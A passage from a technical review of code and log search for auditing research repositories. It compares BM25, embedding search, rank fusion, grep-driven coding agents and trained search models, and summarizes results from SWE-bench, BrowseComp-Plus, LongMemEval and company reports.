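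Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favors BM25 in two ways. They chose BM25's chunk size on the same queries they used for scoring, and they ran every encoder without the instructions that some encoders expect before a query. The advice to index whole files doesn't apply to logs, where length normalization would give a single entry almost no weight.

On pull requests, embeddings still did better than lexical search, mostly because of higher recall. The encoder's recall at 10 was 0.11 to 0.19 higher than whole-file BM25's, but it ranked the first relevant file significantly higher only for the 2022 group. For an auditor, this makes the case for embeddings stronger than the nDCG figures suggest, because an auditor can still read a relevant file that is ranked ninth.

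How researchers count test files changes the result as much as chunking does. On the SWE-bench issues, the encoder ranked a test file first for 59% of queries and BM25 did so for 34%. Counting edited tests as relevant therefore favors the encoder, and doing so increased its lead over whole-file BM25 on the 2026 pull requests from 0.059 to 0.136. SWE-bench's patches exclude tests but a pull request's list of changed files includes them, so a comparison that mixes the two sources can produce a spurious difference. An auditor may well want the tests, since they show what the team checked, but including them is likely to make embeddings look better.

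The wording of the query also affects how embeddings compare with BM25. Xue and colleagues took 351 changes from 36 projects and searched for each one twice, once with the original pull request and once with a language model's tidier description of it. Embeddings' lead over BM25 was 0.091 larger with the original text.

### Rare words that the query and the file share

To see which queries gave embeddings their lead, Xue and colleagues found the rarest word each query shared with its target file, then sorted 604 queries by how rare that word was. Embeddings led whole-file BM25 by 0.125 in the quarter with the most common shared words, while BM25 led by 0.046 in the quarter with the rarest. Without a rare shared word, BM25 has to distinguish among many files that contain the same ordinary words.

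The pattern holds for groups of queries but is weak for single queries (correlation −0.12). Xue and colleagues chose this measure of rarity partly because it worked on their data. When they tested it on 29 new repositories with a prediction fixed in advance, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Embeddings may not work by meaning alone. In another experiment, Xue and colleagues replaced the five rarest shared words in each query with made-up strings. On Python code, the encoder and BM25 both lost between a third and almost half of their nDCG@10, which shows that the encoder needed these words about as much as BM25 did. Many of the replaced words were ordinary ones that carried part of the query's meaning, so the experiment can't separate the loss of a name from the loss of meaning.

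In the invented audit, a question about tuning on validation data contains no rare name from the repository, so embedding search is worth trying first. Once `holdout_b` turns up, the auditor can search for that name with grep.

For queries without rare names, Xue and colleagues use the expansion described earlier, in which a language model guesses likely names from the query. They call it generate-then-grep, although the search itself is BM25. With the expanded queries, BM25 scored higher than embeddings in all four groups (last column of the table), but the lead was statistically significant only on SWE-bench issues. The same expansion raised the encoder's score by only 0.03 to 0.07.

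To check whether the model had memorized these projects, Xue and colleagues tested 116 pull requests opened after the model's release, and expanded BM25 still led embeddings by 0.094. The model can't have memorized those changes, but its training data may include the names used in the projects, which appear widely on the web. Smaller models closed only part of the gap on the SWE-bench issues. For a private repository, whose names the model can't predict, an auditor could first list the file and function names and have the model choose from them.

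This approach saves time in a one-off audit. An 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 seconds to expand a query, while encoding Django took about four minutes. Xue and colleagues estimate that expansion takes less time for up to about 158 queries per repository.

### Fusing two rankings

A search can also run both methods and merge the results. The scores themselves aren't comparable, since a BM25 score can be 6.60 and a cosine cannot exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced it and found that it consistently beat the individual rankings it combined. Each document receives

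$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

where the sum runs over the rankings $r$ that contain the document. The $k$ here is a constant, which Xue and colleagues set to 60, and has nothing to do with the size of a result set. Suppose the auditor searches for "threshold validation", with each log entry indexed as its own chunk, and embeddings happen to put the decisive entry first:

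| Result | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Sum | Fused rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tune_threshold.py` | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323 | 1 |
| `metrics.py` | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 | 2 |
| `docs/guide.md` | 2 | 4 | 1/62 + 1/64 = 0.0318 | 3 |
| Log entry for `holdout_b` | none | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 4 |

The log entry drops from first place to fourth because BM25 didn't find it. With $k = 60$, any file that both methods rank in their first 61 scores higher than a file that one method ranks first and the other misses. In a real repository, dozens of such files could push the entry too far down the list for an auditor to see it. Fusion favors files that both methods find, which usually improves a ranking but lowers evidence that only one method can find. An auditor should therefore also read the top of each list separately. This would have added little on RepoPremium, because BM25's first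 ten results contained few relevant files that the encoder's first ten had missed, but that benchmark has no log entries.

On average, fusion helped. Xue and colleagues developed their methods on 604 queries and then scored them once on 539 others from 91 repositories, which they had kept aside. The nDCG@10 scores were:

| Method | Development queries | Held-back queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on whole files | 0.507 | 0.432 |
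| Embeddings | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Embeddings fused with BM25 | 0.609 | 0.551 |
| BM25 with model-written names | 0.625 | 0.534 |
| Embeddings fused with BM25 and model-written names | 0.638 | 0.578 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the held-back scores count edited tests as relevant. Fusion's gain over embeddings shrank from 0.060 to 0.019 on the held-back queries, or to 0.027 with those tests excluded. The extra gain from model-written names came from three large projects and disappeared when every repository was weighted equally.

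Fusion can also worsen results when one of the lists is poor. Caumartin and colleagues fused a BM25 search over source code with a BM25 search over file paths. On SWE-bench Verified, a relevant file appeared in the first five results for 67.6% of issues with the code search alone, 28.4% with the path search alone, and 54.8% with the two fused.

It would be better still to know in advance which method will win. BM25 strictly beat the encoder on 24% of the SWE-bench issues, and always picking the better list would have added about 0.09 to embeddings' nDCG@10. Xue and colleagues built about 30 routers, programs that choose a method for each query from its wording and from the two lists. They also asked two language models to choose. Predictions from the query alone were no better than chance. Only one router showed a reliable gain during development, and on the held-back queries it beat constant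 fusion by 0.005, where perfect choices would have gained 0.077. So an auditor has no good way to tell from a question which search to trust, and should run both. (For coding agents the choice may matter less, since four different search tools gave similar results on 96 tasks.)

### PatchRecall and its baselines

In *PatchRecall*, Dihan, Awal and Ahsan (2026) report a clearer advantage for embeddings. They searched for the files that each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified patches edited, using BM25, the older word-weighting method TF-IDF, and the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. The encoder had the highest recall at every cutoff. BM25 was competitive when the search returned only a few files but improved less as the list grew.

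It's hard to know how much weight to give this result. Dihan and colleagues don't state BM25's constants or its tokenizer, both of which can change its results a great deal. They also don't mention splitting files into chunks for the encoder, which by default ignores everything after the first 384 tokens. If they encoded whole files, the encoder ranked most of them by their opening lines, and its win would suggest a weak BM25 more than a strong encoder. Xue and colleagues' results on mostly the same issues also suggest this. In their tests, the general-purpose encoder e5-base-v2 led BM25 by 0.058 when both used small chunks, but trailed by 0.030 once BM25 had its best chunk size.

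Caumartin and colleagues tested this with better documentation, naming their BM25 software and its settings. On the same 500 issues, three of their four encoders had a hit rate at 5 of 73% to 77%, compared with 68% for BM25 and 53% for the fourth encoder. On Long Code Arena, a benchmark that covers Java and Kotlin as well as Python, BM25 scored 63% and no encoder scored higher. A good encoder probably does have higher recall than BM25 on SWE-bench Verified, as Dihan and colleagues found, but the advantage depends on the encoder and didn't appear on Long Code Arena.

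PatchRecall's own method combines BM25 with evidence from similar issues. It finds the ten most similar issues among 1,794 others in SWE-bench and collects the files that their patches edited. It then rescales these files' scores and BM25's to run from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average. Recall was highest when the two sources had roughly equal weight. Dihan and colleagues don't mention filtering issues by date, so a later fix could have pointed to the files that needed editing for an earlier issue. An audit of new research code may have no history of similar problems to draw on.

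### Indexing descriptions of the code

Caumartin and colleagues tested short summaries of each file's role, which could also help embeddings connect a question in ordinary English to program code. They compared these summaries with longer technical summaries, invented bug reports, file paths and the code itself. The table gives the hit rate at 5 on SWE-bench Verified for three of these.

| Search method | File paths | Role summaries | Source code |
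|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.4% | 44.0% | 67.6% |
| GTE-Large | 52.2% | 69.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 62.6% | 62.6% | 76.8% |
| CodeXEmbed | 51.6% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| BGE-Large | 50.4% | 66.4% | 73.2% |

BM25's results dropped the most when summaries replaced code, presumably because a summary leaves out most of the names that BM25 could match. Three of the encoders also did better with code, but CodeXEmbed lost less than a percentage point with summaries about a twentieth of the size. On Long Code Arena, three of the four encoders did better with summaries than with code. The longer technical summaries were about six times the size of the short ones but not consistently better.

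A language model invented five plausible bug reports for each file, so that one might resemble the real report. But a file can fail in far more than five ways, and BM25 then found a relevant file for only 9.4% of SWE-bench issues.

Summaries work better as an addition to the code than as a replacement. Fusing the code and summary rankings raised Qwen 3's hit rate on SWE-bench Verified from 76.8% to 80.8%. Fusing code with file paths, which take up almost no space, raised it to 82.4%.

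Summaries bring a further risk in an audit, because a model that summarizes a file tends to repeat the file's description of itself. It would probably write that `tune_threshold.py` tunes the threshold on held-out data. That summary would rank high for a question about validation data, but it would only restate the claim the auditor is trying to check. Summaries also go out of date when the code changes, and Caumartin and colleagues didn't include the cost of updating them in their calculations. An auditor can use summaries to choose which files to open, but has to take the evidence from the code and the log.

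## Agents that search with grep and the shell

After a search index returns a list of matches, someone still has to open the files, read them and decide what to search for next. A language model can do this itself if its software lets it run commands in a shell, the text interface for using programs such as grep. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code search repositories this way, without first building an index.

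### The loop, run on "holdout_b"

The model starts by guessing a word from the question and running grep for it. It reads the lines around a promising match, picks up a name it didn't know before and searches for that name. It carries on until it decides that it has seen enough. To check whether the invented team tuned its threshold on validation data, a model might run these commands:

```
grep -rl "validation" .              # lists 40 files, but not the tuning script
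grep -rl "threshold" .               # lists 9 files, including tune_threshold.py
grep -n -C 3 "load" tune_threshold.py    # shows load_split("holdout_b")
grep -rn "holdout_b" .               # shows the script and one line of the log
```

Here `-r` searches every folder, `-l` lists only file names, `-n` adds line numbers, and `-C 3` also prints three lines on either side of each match. The last command prints the log entry `holdout_b -> data/test.csv`, which refutes the claim.

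The first guess was wrong, but it wasted only one command. The third command's output included the name used in the fourth. A single query can't build on what an earlier command found, however well the search ranks its results.

The loop can still fail if the model stops too early. After the third command, it has a tuning script that loads "holdout", a word many people use for validation data. The model could reasonably conclude that the claim is true and stop one command before finding the entry that shows it is false. If the agent uses ripgrep with its default filters, the fourth command may skip the log, which gives the model even more reason to stop. Once the model has the entry, it should still read the surrounding lines to make sure they belong to the run that produced the reported threshold.

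### Replacing an embedding index with a shell

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) named this way of searching "direct corpus interaction" in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. They tested it mainly on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions about a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents averaging about 5,000 words each. The benchmark labels the documents that support each answer as gold documents. They compared two agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One had a search tool built on a large encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the other ran in Claude Code with shell tools and no index. Accuracy was 69.0% with the encoder and 80.0% with the shell, and the cost of answering all the questions fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

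The agents differed in more than their search tools, however. Claude Code has its own prompts and its own way of managing a long conversation. The shell agent could also open any file and read around a match, while the agent with the encoder saw mostly short snippets. The 11 points therefore reflect all of these differences, not just how well grep finds documents.

Li and colleagues examined the 176 questions that only the shell agent answered correctly. The other agent had found at least one gold document on 142 of them and every gold document on 59. On those 59, it had some part of every document it needed but still answered wrongly, perhaps because the snippets left out the decisive lines. Only 9.1% of the shell agent's commands read whole documents, while 22.3% chained searches together and 18.0% looked at a few lines near a match.

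A smaller test shows the difference more clearly. Li and colleagues gave 100 of the questions to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, with each of three search tools. They counted a document as found if any part of it appeared in the text returned to the agent.

| Search tool | Questions with at least one gold document found | Average share of gold documents found | Questions answered correctly | Average tool calls |
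|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63% | 42.8% | 32% | 19 |
| Embeddings | 74% | 56.7% | 45% | 18 |
| Shell | 70% | 28.0% | 73% | 35 |

The shell agent found half as many of the gold documents as the agent with embeddings, yet answered far more questions. It found at least one gold document for only 70 questions but answered 73 correctly, so at least three of its correct answers must have come from other documents or from what the model already knew.

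When Li and colleagues limited the agent to grep and a command for reading files, it made as few calls as with BM25 and its accuracy was 61%. This is still 16 points higher than with embeddings, so most of the advantage doesn't require complicated shell commands.

They explain the advantage by how precisely the agent reads. To measure this, they divided each document into segments of equal length. If a document has $b$ segments and the agent sees a passage of $a$ segments, the passage scores

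$$1-\frac{\log a}{\log b}$$

In a document of 100 segments, a passage of one segment scores 1, a passage of ten scores 0.5 and the whole document scores 0. The shell agent averaged 0.484 and the agent with embeddings averaged 0.217, counting only the best passage from each gold document found. But short output scores higher, and grep produces short output by design. The scores show a difference between the two agents but don't prove that it caused the better answers.

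### Why the trade suits answering and harms auditing

A BrowseComp-Plus question has several clues and one right answer. Once an agent finds a page that fits all the clues, it can be fairly sure of the answer and gains little from the other gold documents, so finding 28% of the gold documents can be enough to answer correctly.

An auditor that finds the `holdout_b` log entry can also stop searching, because the entry proves the claim false. But concluding that the team never used the test data requires a complete search, and an agent that sees about a quarter of the relevant documents hasn't done one. An auditor that stops early therefore passes false claims much more often than it rejects true ones.

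The 28% comes from agents that only had to give an answer. An agent told to list every place where the code reads data might search longer, but this experiment can't show how much more it would find. Asking for the list is still sensible, because a person can check it against the repository but can't check a bare statement that the claim is true.

On long runs, command output eventually fills the model's context window. In one version of Li and colleagues' agent, the software cut each output to 20,000 characters. When the total passed 240,000 characters, it replaced all but the latest 12 turns with short placeholders. This didn't hurt accuracy, which was 77% with the cuts and 72% without them on 100 questions. But an auditing agent has to quote the evidence in its report, and may need a line at the end of a run that it read in the first hour. It should save each finding to a file immediately,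 with the path and line number.

### What happens as the collection grows

Grep doesn't rank files by relevance, so a larger collection produces more irrelevant matches for the model to read. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to the collection and ran the Claude Code agent on 100 questions. Doubling the collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 80.0% on the full question set with the original collection. The agent ran out of tool calls on 20 questions.

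The true accuracy may be even lower than 37.5%. A single run of 100 questions can't produce that figure, but 30 correct answers out of 80 would. If Li and colleagues left out the 20 unfinished questions, accuracy over all 100 was 30%.

Few repositories come near this size. Logs are more of a concern, because a common word can match tens of thousands of nearly identical lines, and the software may cut off the output before the relevant one.

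One remedy is to use embeddings to decide which documents grep searches first. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), an encoder ranks the documents for a query written by the agent, and ripgrep scans them in that order, so matches from the highest-ranked documents appear before the output reaches its limit. With GPT-5.4 mini on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, this method reached 80% accuracy with an average of 29.8 tool calls, while plain shell search reached 78% with 99.1. A version that also ranked the matching excerpts reached 84% with 23.9 calls, and still reached 79% in a collection of a million documents. A difference of a few questions in 100 could be chance, but the reduction in tool calls is large.

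However, ripgrep scans only the documents on the ranked list, so an empty result no longer shows that a string is absent from the collection. An auditor could use the ranking to find a first lead, then run plain grep over the whole collection before concluding that a string is absent.

### Chat histories and the effect of agent software

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared grep with embeddings in several kinds of agent software. They used 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks about details in long chat histories, such as dates and preferences. The benchmark contains no code. They ran five models in their own software, Chronos, and in command-line agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which gave ten combinations of model and software.

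When the search tool printed its results directly into the conversation, grep beat embeddings in all ten combinations, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the tool saved its results to a file that the agent had to open, embeddings led in five of the ten. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 answered 93.1% of the questions when it saw grep's matches directly, but only 55.2% when it had to get them from a file. An agent can evidently fail because it doesn't read results that the search has already found.

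The software seemed to matter as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. But Chronos starts every question by showing the model the top 15 results of an embedding search, so its grep scores also reflect that search.

In a second experiment, Sen and colleagues tested whether distracting text harms one method more than the other. They kept the chat sessions that contained the answer and added unrelated ones, increasing the total in steps from 5 sessions to the full history, which had between 39 and 66. Accuracy changed little. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 went from 91.4% with 5 sessions to 94.0% with the full history when it used grep, and from 77.6% to 72.4% when it used embeddings.

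These results are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, which also used the full history. Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in that experiment and 94.0% in this one. That 17.3-point gap is larger than eight of the ten differences between grep and embeddings in the first experiment. Other results reversed direction. With the full history, embeddings now led for three of the five models in Chronos, and Opus 4.6 with grep did better in Claude Code than in Chronos.

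So the study gives little reason to prefer either method. It suggests that a result for grep or embeddings may not carry over to another agent, or even to a second run of the same one. An auditor who depends on an agent should test the whole setup by hiding a few known lines in the material and checking that the agent reports them.

Sen and colleagues point out that their questions often depend on exact dates and counts, which favors grep, and that code might give different results. They don't claim that grep is better in general. Audits of logs often depend on exact values too, so the results from chat histories may be more relevant to log audits than they first appear.

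### Tests on code

Besides testing rankings, Xue and colleagues gave one agent 96 programming tasks with each of four search tools: a shell with grep, a lexical index, an embedding index, and a router that chose between methods. They counted a task as a success only if the agent edited exactly the files that the real change had edited. The four tools' success rates were within about 0.04 of each other, a difference of roughly four tasks. On a subset of 30 tasks, four setups with three different models had success rates from 0.03 to 0.30, or one to nine tasks.

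Xue and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of search tool. They used only 30 tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is plausible because a better model guesses better search terms and recovers from bad ones. Their measure suits an auditor's needs better than a hit rate does, because a task fails if even one file is missed. Even the best setup failed on 70% of the tasks, although in some of those failures the agent probably found the right file and then edited the wrong one.

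Small models benefit more from embeddings. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained models with fewer than two billion parameters to find the files that an issue concerns. One group of agents had only a shell with grep, and the other also had colgrep, a search tool that stores one vector per token and accepts descriptions in ordinary English. An agent can also give colgrep a pattern so that it ranks only matching code.

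The table shows results for their main model, Qwen3-1.7B. F1 combines precision and recall into one score and is high only when both are high. SWE-bench Lite contains Python issues, and Multi-SWE-bench Flash covers seven other languages.

| Measure, in % | grep | colgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of files before training, SWE-bench Lite | 26.1 | 56.5 |
| Recall of files after training, SWE-bench Lite | 70.6 | 72.7 |
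| F1 for files after training, SWE-bench Lite | 63.8 | 67.3 |
| F1 for files after training, Multi-SWE-bench Flash | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| F1 for functions after training, SWE-bench Lite | 25.1 | 9.5 |

Before training, the small model was poor at guessing what to search for, and colgrep more than doubled its recall. Training cut colgrep's lead in F1 for files from 17.0 points to 3.8 on the seven languages other than Python. But when Lasbordes and colleagues trained the models only on Python and tested them on the other languages, the agents with grep scored 14.9 points lower than with multilingual training, and the agents with colgrep only 2.1 lower. Embeddings seem to help most when the model doesn't know what names to expect.

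The last row matters for audits, which usually depend on particular lines. The agent with grep was much better at naming the right function but slightly worse at naming the right file. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that exact matching helps tell similar functions apart. Their agents rarely used colgrep's pattern option, which might have given them the same benefit. For an auditor, this is another reason to find the file with embeddings and then use grep inside it.

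Lasbordes and colleagues also measured what the loop adds to a single search. They ran colgrep once with the full text of each issue and credited it with every gold file in the first ten results, without penalizing it for wrong files. This single search reached an F1 of 59.7 on SWE-bench Lite. An agent that wrote its own queries but had to answer after one round of searching reached 61.9, and an agent with up to ten rounds reached 67.3. The second agent made only slightly more searches on average than the first (2.06 against 2.00). Its advantage came from opening and checking the files before it answered.

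None of these small agents would be enough for an audit on its own. Even the version with the highest recall missed about 24% of the files on SWE-bench Lite. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the much larger model that produced the training examples, found 90.7% of the files using colgrep, with no special training. However, only about half of the files it named were correct.

### Nine bugs in Kubernetes

Most of these tests use repositories of moderate size, but in April 2026 an engineer compared search methods on Kubernetes, which has millions of lines of code. The comparison was for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. The engineer took nine bugs that contributors were still fixing and gave Claude Opus 4.6 only each bug's description. One agent searched an index that combined BM25 with embeddings and saw only snippets. A second had the same index and a local copy of the files. A third had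 the local copy and tools such as grep and find, which looks up files by name.

| Setup | Average time | Average number of model calls | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index only | 1 min 16 s | 4 | 187,000 |
| Index and local files | 2 min 25 s | 8 | 264,000 |
| Local files only | 2 min 24 s | 6 | 189,000 |

Most of the tokens were repeats, because every call to the model sends the whole conversation again. The agent with local files read only 23,000 new tokens per bug. In *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark of search in long-term memory, an agent that searched chat records with grep used an average of 80,300 tokens on questions that needed one record and 208,600 on questions that needed several. Each question cost less than one US cent at that benchmark's prices, so cost is rarely a good reason for an auditor to stop searching.

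Nine bugs are too few to rank the three setups, but in all three the agents tended to fix the visible fault and stop. For a bug in the sorting of container records, the agent with only the index corrected one sorting function and missed a second. For a bug in Windows networking, all three agents fixed the central fault but missed changes needed in other files. In a third case, both agents with local files saw that the code already contained part of a fix and stopped before finding the rest. An auditor could make the same mistake by reporting the first use of test data it finds and missing a second that affects a different result.

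The engineer also had to force the agents to use the index, because in early trials agents with both tools skipped it whenever the bug report named a file. All the setups did well when a report named the file, the function and the expected behavior, but claims in research papers are rarely that specific.

### What companies report about their own agents

The companies that make coding agents have far more usage data than academic researchers do. They also sell search tools and usually publish only a few figures, so their results warrant some caution.

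Augment's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) describes an agent that solved 65.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, then the top published score. Augment tried adding embedding search but concluded that search wasn't the bottleneck, because grep and find were enough. But it describes embeddings as critical to its commercial product, where codebases are larger and requests vaguer.

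Colin Flaherty, who helped build the agent, explained the result in jxnl.co's interview *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*. The agent made up for its simple tools by trying different searches until it found what it needed. Flaherty expects embeddings to matter more in large codebases, in ordinary prose such as chat messages and documentation, and in outside code that the model hasn't memorized. New research code and its logs fit that last description well.

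To persist, an agent also needs a signal that its search isn't finished. Augment instructed the agent to write a script that reproduced the error and to rerun it after the fix. If the agent had edited the wrong file, the error would still appear, giving it a reason to keep searching. An agent auditing a repository and its logs gets no such signal, so it can stop too early with no visible sign of failure.

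A later Augment post promoting the company's own embedding index describes a case where agents stopped too early. The task was to fix the handling of a password-scrambling method in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Grep easily found the high-level functions, and most agents stopped there, but the fix belonged in a low-level function that a test called directly. Augment reports that its index found this function. The case shows that the problem exists, but one example chosen by the seller is weak evidence of how often an index solves it.

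Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has published the most detailed case for embeddings. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain (2025) compared the company's agent with and without embedding search on a private set of questions about codebases. The agent had grep in both cases. Accuracy was 12.5% higher on average with embedding search, ranging from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. The three don't report the underlying scores or say whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

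Cursor also ran an experiment that gave embedding search to only one of two groups of users. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when the agent had embedding search, or 2.6% more in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Without it, requests that expressed dissatisfaction rose by 2.2%. These effects are small partly because many requests need no search. Cursor had trained its encoder on records of earlier agent sessions, using a language model to judge which code would have helped at each step. A publicly available encoder without this training may do less well.

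GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a more modest result. When GitHub added embedding search to its agent, tasks took 2% less time and the quality of the work didn't change.

The company results and the academic ones are compatible. Cursor and GitHub measured what embeddings add to an agent that already has grep, and Cursor found that the effect was larger in large codebases. Augment saw no need for embeddings on a benchmark of well-known Python projects, where a model can often guess the names to search for. For an auditor searching an unfamiliar repository, adding embedding search to the shell is an easy precaution, but none of these results is evidence that it could replace grep.

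### Training a model to search

Some developers train models to search, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many searches and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. How the score weighs precision against recall determines how much the model favors returning only relevant results over finding all of them.

Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, describe two such models from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. The models run up to eight commands at once in each of at most four rounds, the last of which gives the answer. According to the company, they match leading models of the time at finding relevant code and take about a tenth of the time. Both the training and the evaluation used a version of the F score:

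$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $\beta$ sets how much recall counts. Pan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for evaluation, which favors precision. Suppose one searcher in the `holdout_b` case returns only the tuning script, while another returns the script, the log and two irrelevant files. The first has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.83. The second has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.56. With $\beta = 2$, the two scores swap.

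Pan and colleagues chose this weighting because irrelevant text harmed their coding agent more than missing text did, and the agent could usually find the missing text with a few more searches. That makes sense for an agent that will notice when something is missing, but an auditor often won't, so a tool trained this way is a poor choice for audits, even if it is fast.

Developers could instead train a searcher for recall. Lasbordes and colleagues trained one version of their small agent on F1 and another on $F_\beta$ with $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight. On SWE-bench Lite, the second raised recall from 72.7% to 75.8%, while precision fell from 64.8% to 47.0%. On the seven other languages, recall rose from 52.8% to 58.9%. The recall gains are modest for the loss of precision, but an auditor would usually accept that loss.

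Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GrepSeek*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer questions by running shell commands on 21 million Wikipedia passages. They first used a larger model, given the answers, to build example searches by working backward from each answer, then used reinforcement learning to improve the smaller model's own attempts. Across eight sets of questions, the trained model averaged 0.523, compared with 0.495 for the best agent that used embeddings. It did better on most questions that required several steps but worse on PopQA, a set about less famous people and things, where accents in names sometimes prevented an exact match.

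Salemi and colleagues also report that the trained model consistently ended its commands with `| head`, which keeps only the first few lines of output, usually between five and ten. Since grep doesn't rank its matches, this sometimes kept weaker passages and cut better ones further down. Truncating output this way would be dangerous in an audit. In the invented repository, `grep -rn "holdout" . | head -5` could easily return five lines of documentation and nothing from the log. Replacing `head -5` with `wc -l` prints the number of matching lines, so the auditor knows how many there are to read.

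## What search misses in SWE-bench and similar bug-fixing tasks

To measure how much a search misses, researchers need tasks with known answers. Bug fixes supply thousands of these, with the files edited in each fix serving as the correct answers, or gold files. Most of the evidence on misses in code search comes from bug-fixing tasks, especially those in SWE-bench.

### How a bug fix becomes an answer key

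Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. The average task's codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The average fix edits 1.7 files, 3 functions and 33 lines.

To score localization, an evaluator restores the repository to its state just before the fix and compares the files a system returns with the files the fix edited, called the gold files. Lasbordes and colleagues also derive gold functions from the fix by finding the function that encloses each edited line in the old version. They calculate precision, recall and F1 for each issue, score an empty answer as zero, and average over the issues, so an issue with one gold file counts as much as an issue with ten.

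The list of files edited by a fix is an incomplete answer key for search. If a fix creates a new file, no search of the old repository can find it. *CuraLoc* (2026), which describes a system for locating faults, counts only 454 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as scoreable. Jimenez and colleagues also point out that the edited files may not contain everything a reader needs to understand how the code behaves.

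### From the 2023 baseline to current systems

Jimenez and colleagues ranked each project's files with BM25, using the issue as the query, and gave a model as many of the top files as fit within a token limit. The table shows how often those included the gold files, and how many issues Claude 2, the best model they tested, then solved.

| Token limit | All gold files | At least one | None | Solved by Claude 2 |
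|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 26.1% | 34.8% | 65.2% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 39.8% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 45.9% | 58.4% | 41.6% | 1.22% |

With a 27,000-token limit, BM25 returned every gold file for about 40% of issues and none for almost half. The longest file lists had the best recall, but Claude 2 solved the fewest issues with them. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models of the time couldn't pick out the faulty code from so much text.

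Localization has improved a lot since then. The fairest comparison uses SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 issues whose fixes each edit a single file. In *Reformulate, Retrieve, Localize* (Caumartin and Melo, 2025), plain BM25 ranked that file first for 40% of the issues. Two systems in which a language model explores the repository, *SHERLOC* (2026) and *FastCode* (2026), reached 84.3% and 86.1%. Both used models from 2025, so a system built on a current model would probably do better.

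The results drop sharply when researchers score chunks of code instead of files. *SHERLOC* reports chunk recall of 39% on SWE-bench Lite and 41% on SWE-bench Verified. An auditor who needs a particular line can't assume that a system with 84% accuracy on files will find it.

### What extra recall costs

The simplest way to raise recall is to read further down the list. Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this in *SWE-Tester*, where they trained models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs. They first had to find the faulty source files for the 433 issues in their benchmark.

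| Search | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, first file | 39.6% | 43.6% |
| BM25, first 4 files | 16.9% | 59.7% |
| BM25, first 30 files | 3.4% | 87.7% |
| Trained model choosing among those 30 | 58.7% | 58.7% |

At 30 files, a precision of 3.4% means that about one file in the list is relevant. Each extra file also adds less recall as the list grows, with a gain of about 5 points per file from one file to four and about 1 point per file from four to 30.

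The last row shows where a two-stage search loses evidence. BM25's 30 files lacked 12.3% of the gold files. The trained model then chose among the 30 from an outline of each, and lost another 29 points. Soni and colleagues accept this loss to keep irrelevant files away from the model that writes the tests, but an auditor can read all 30. At 500 lines each, they come to 15,000 lines. That is a lot for a person, but a language model can manage it, particularly if it reads one file at a time. Reading them all together may be unwise, since *The Recall Trap* (2026) found that tuning a search for maximum recall reduced the number of issues solved when the space for code was limited to a fixed size.

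### From a crash report to its cause

*KGYM* (Mathai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested BM25 on a much harder task, using 279 crashes of the Linux kernel, which has over 20 million lines of code in about 50,000 files. The query was the crash report, which averages 84 lines and includes at least one stack trace. Fixes changed 1.28 files on average, so there was usually only one gold file to find. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, BM25's first three files included every gold file for 2.9% of crashes, and its first 20 did so for 10.5%. For 89.1% of crashes, the first 20 contained no gold file.

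With ten attempts per crash, GPT-4 Turbo solved 5.4% of the crashes when it was given the right files and 0.7% when it was given the files BM25 retrieved. Current models would surely solve more, but BM25 would still rank the files the same way.

This failure is partly due to the size of the kernel, but probably more to the query. In one example from Mathai and colleagues, the stack trace names the file that the developer later fixed, but it also names several general-purpose files that handle any device, and BM25 adds up the scores for all of these words. An auditor with a stack trace should first extract the file paths and open those files, and only then run a ranked search on the full text.

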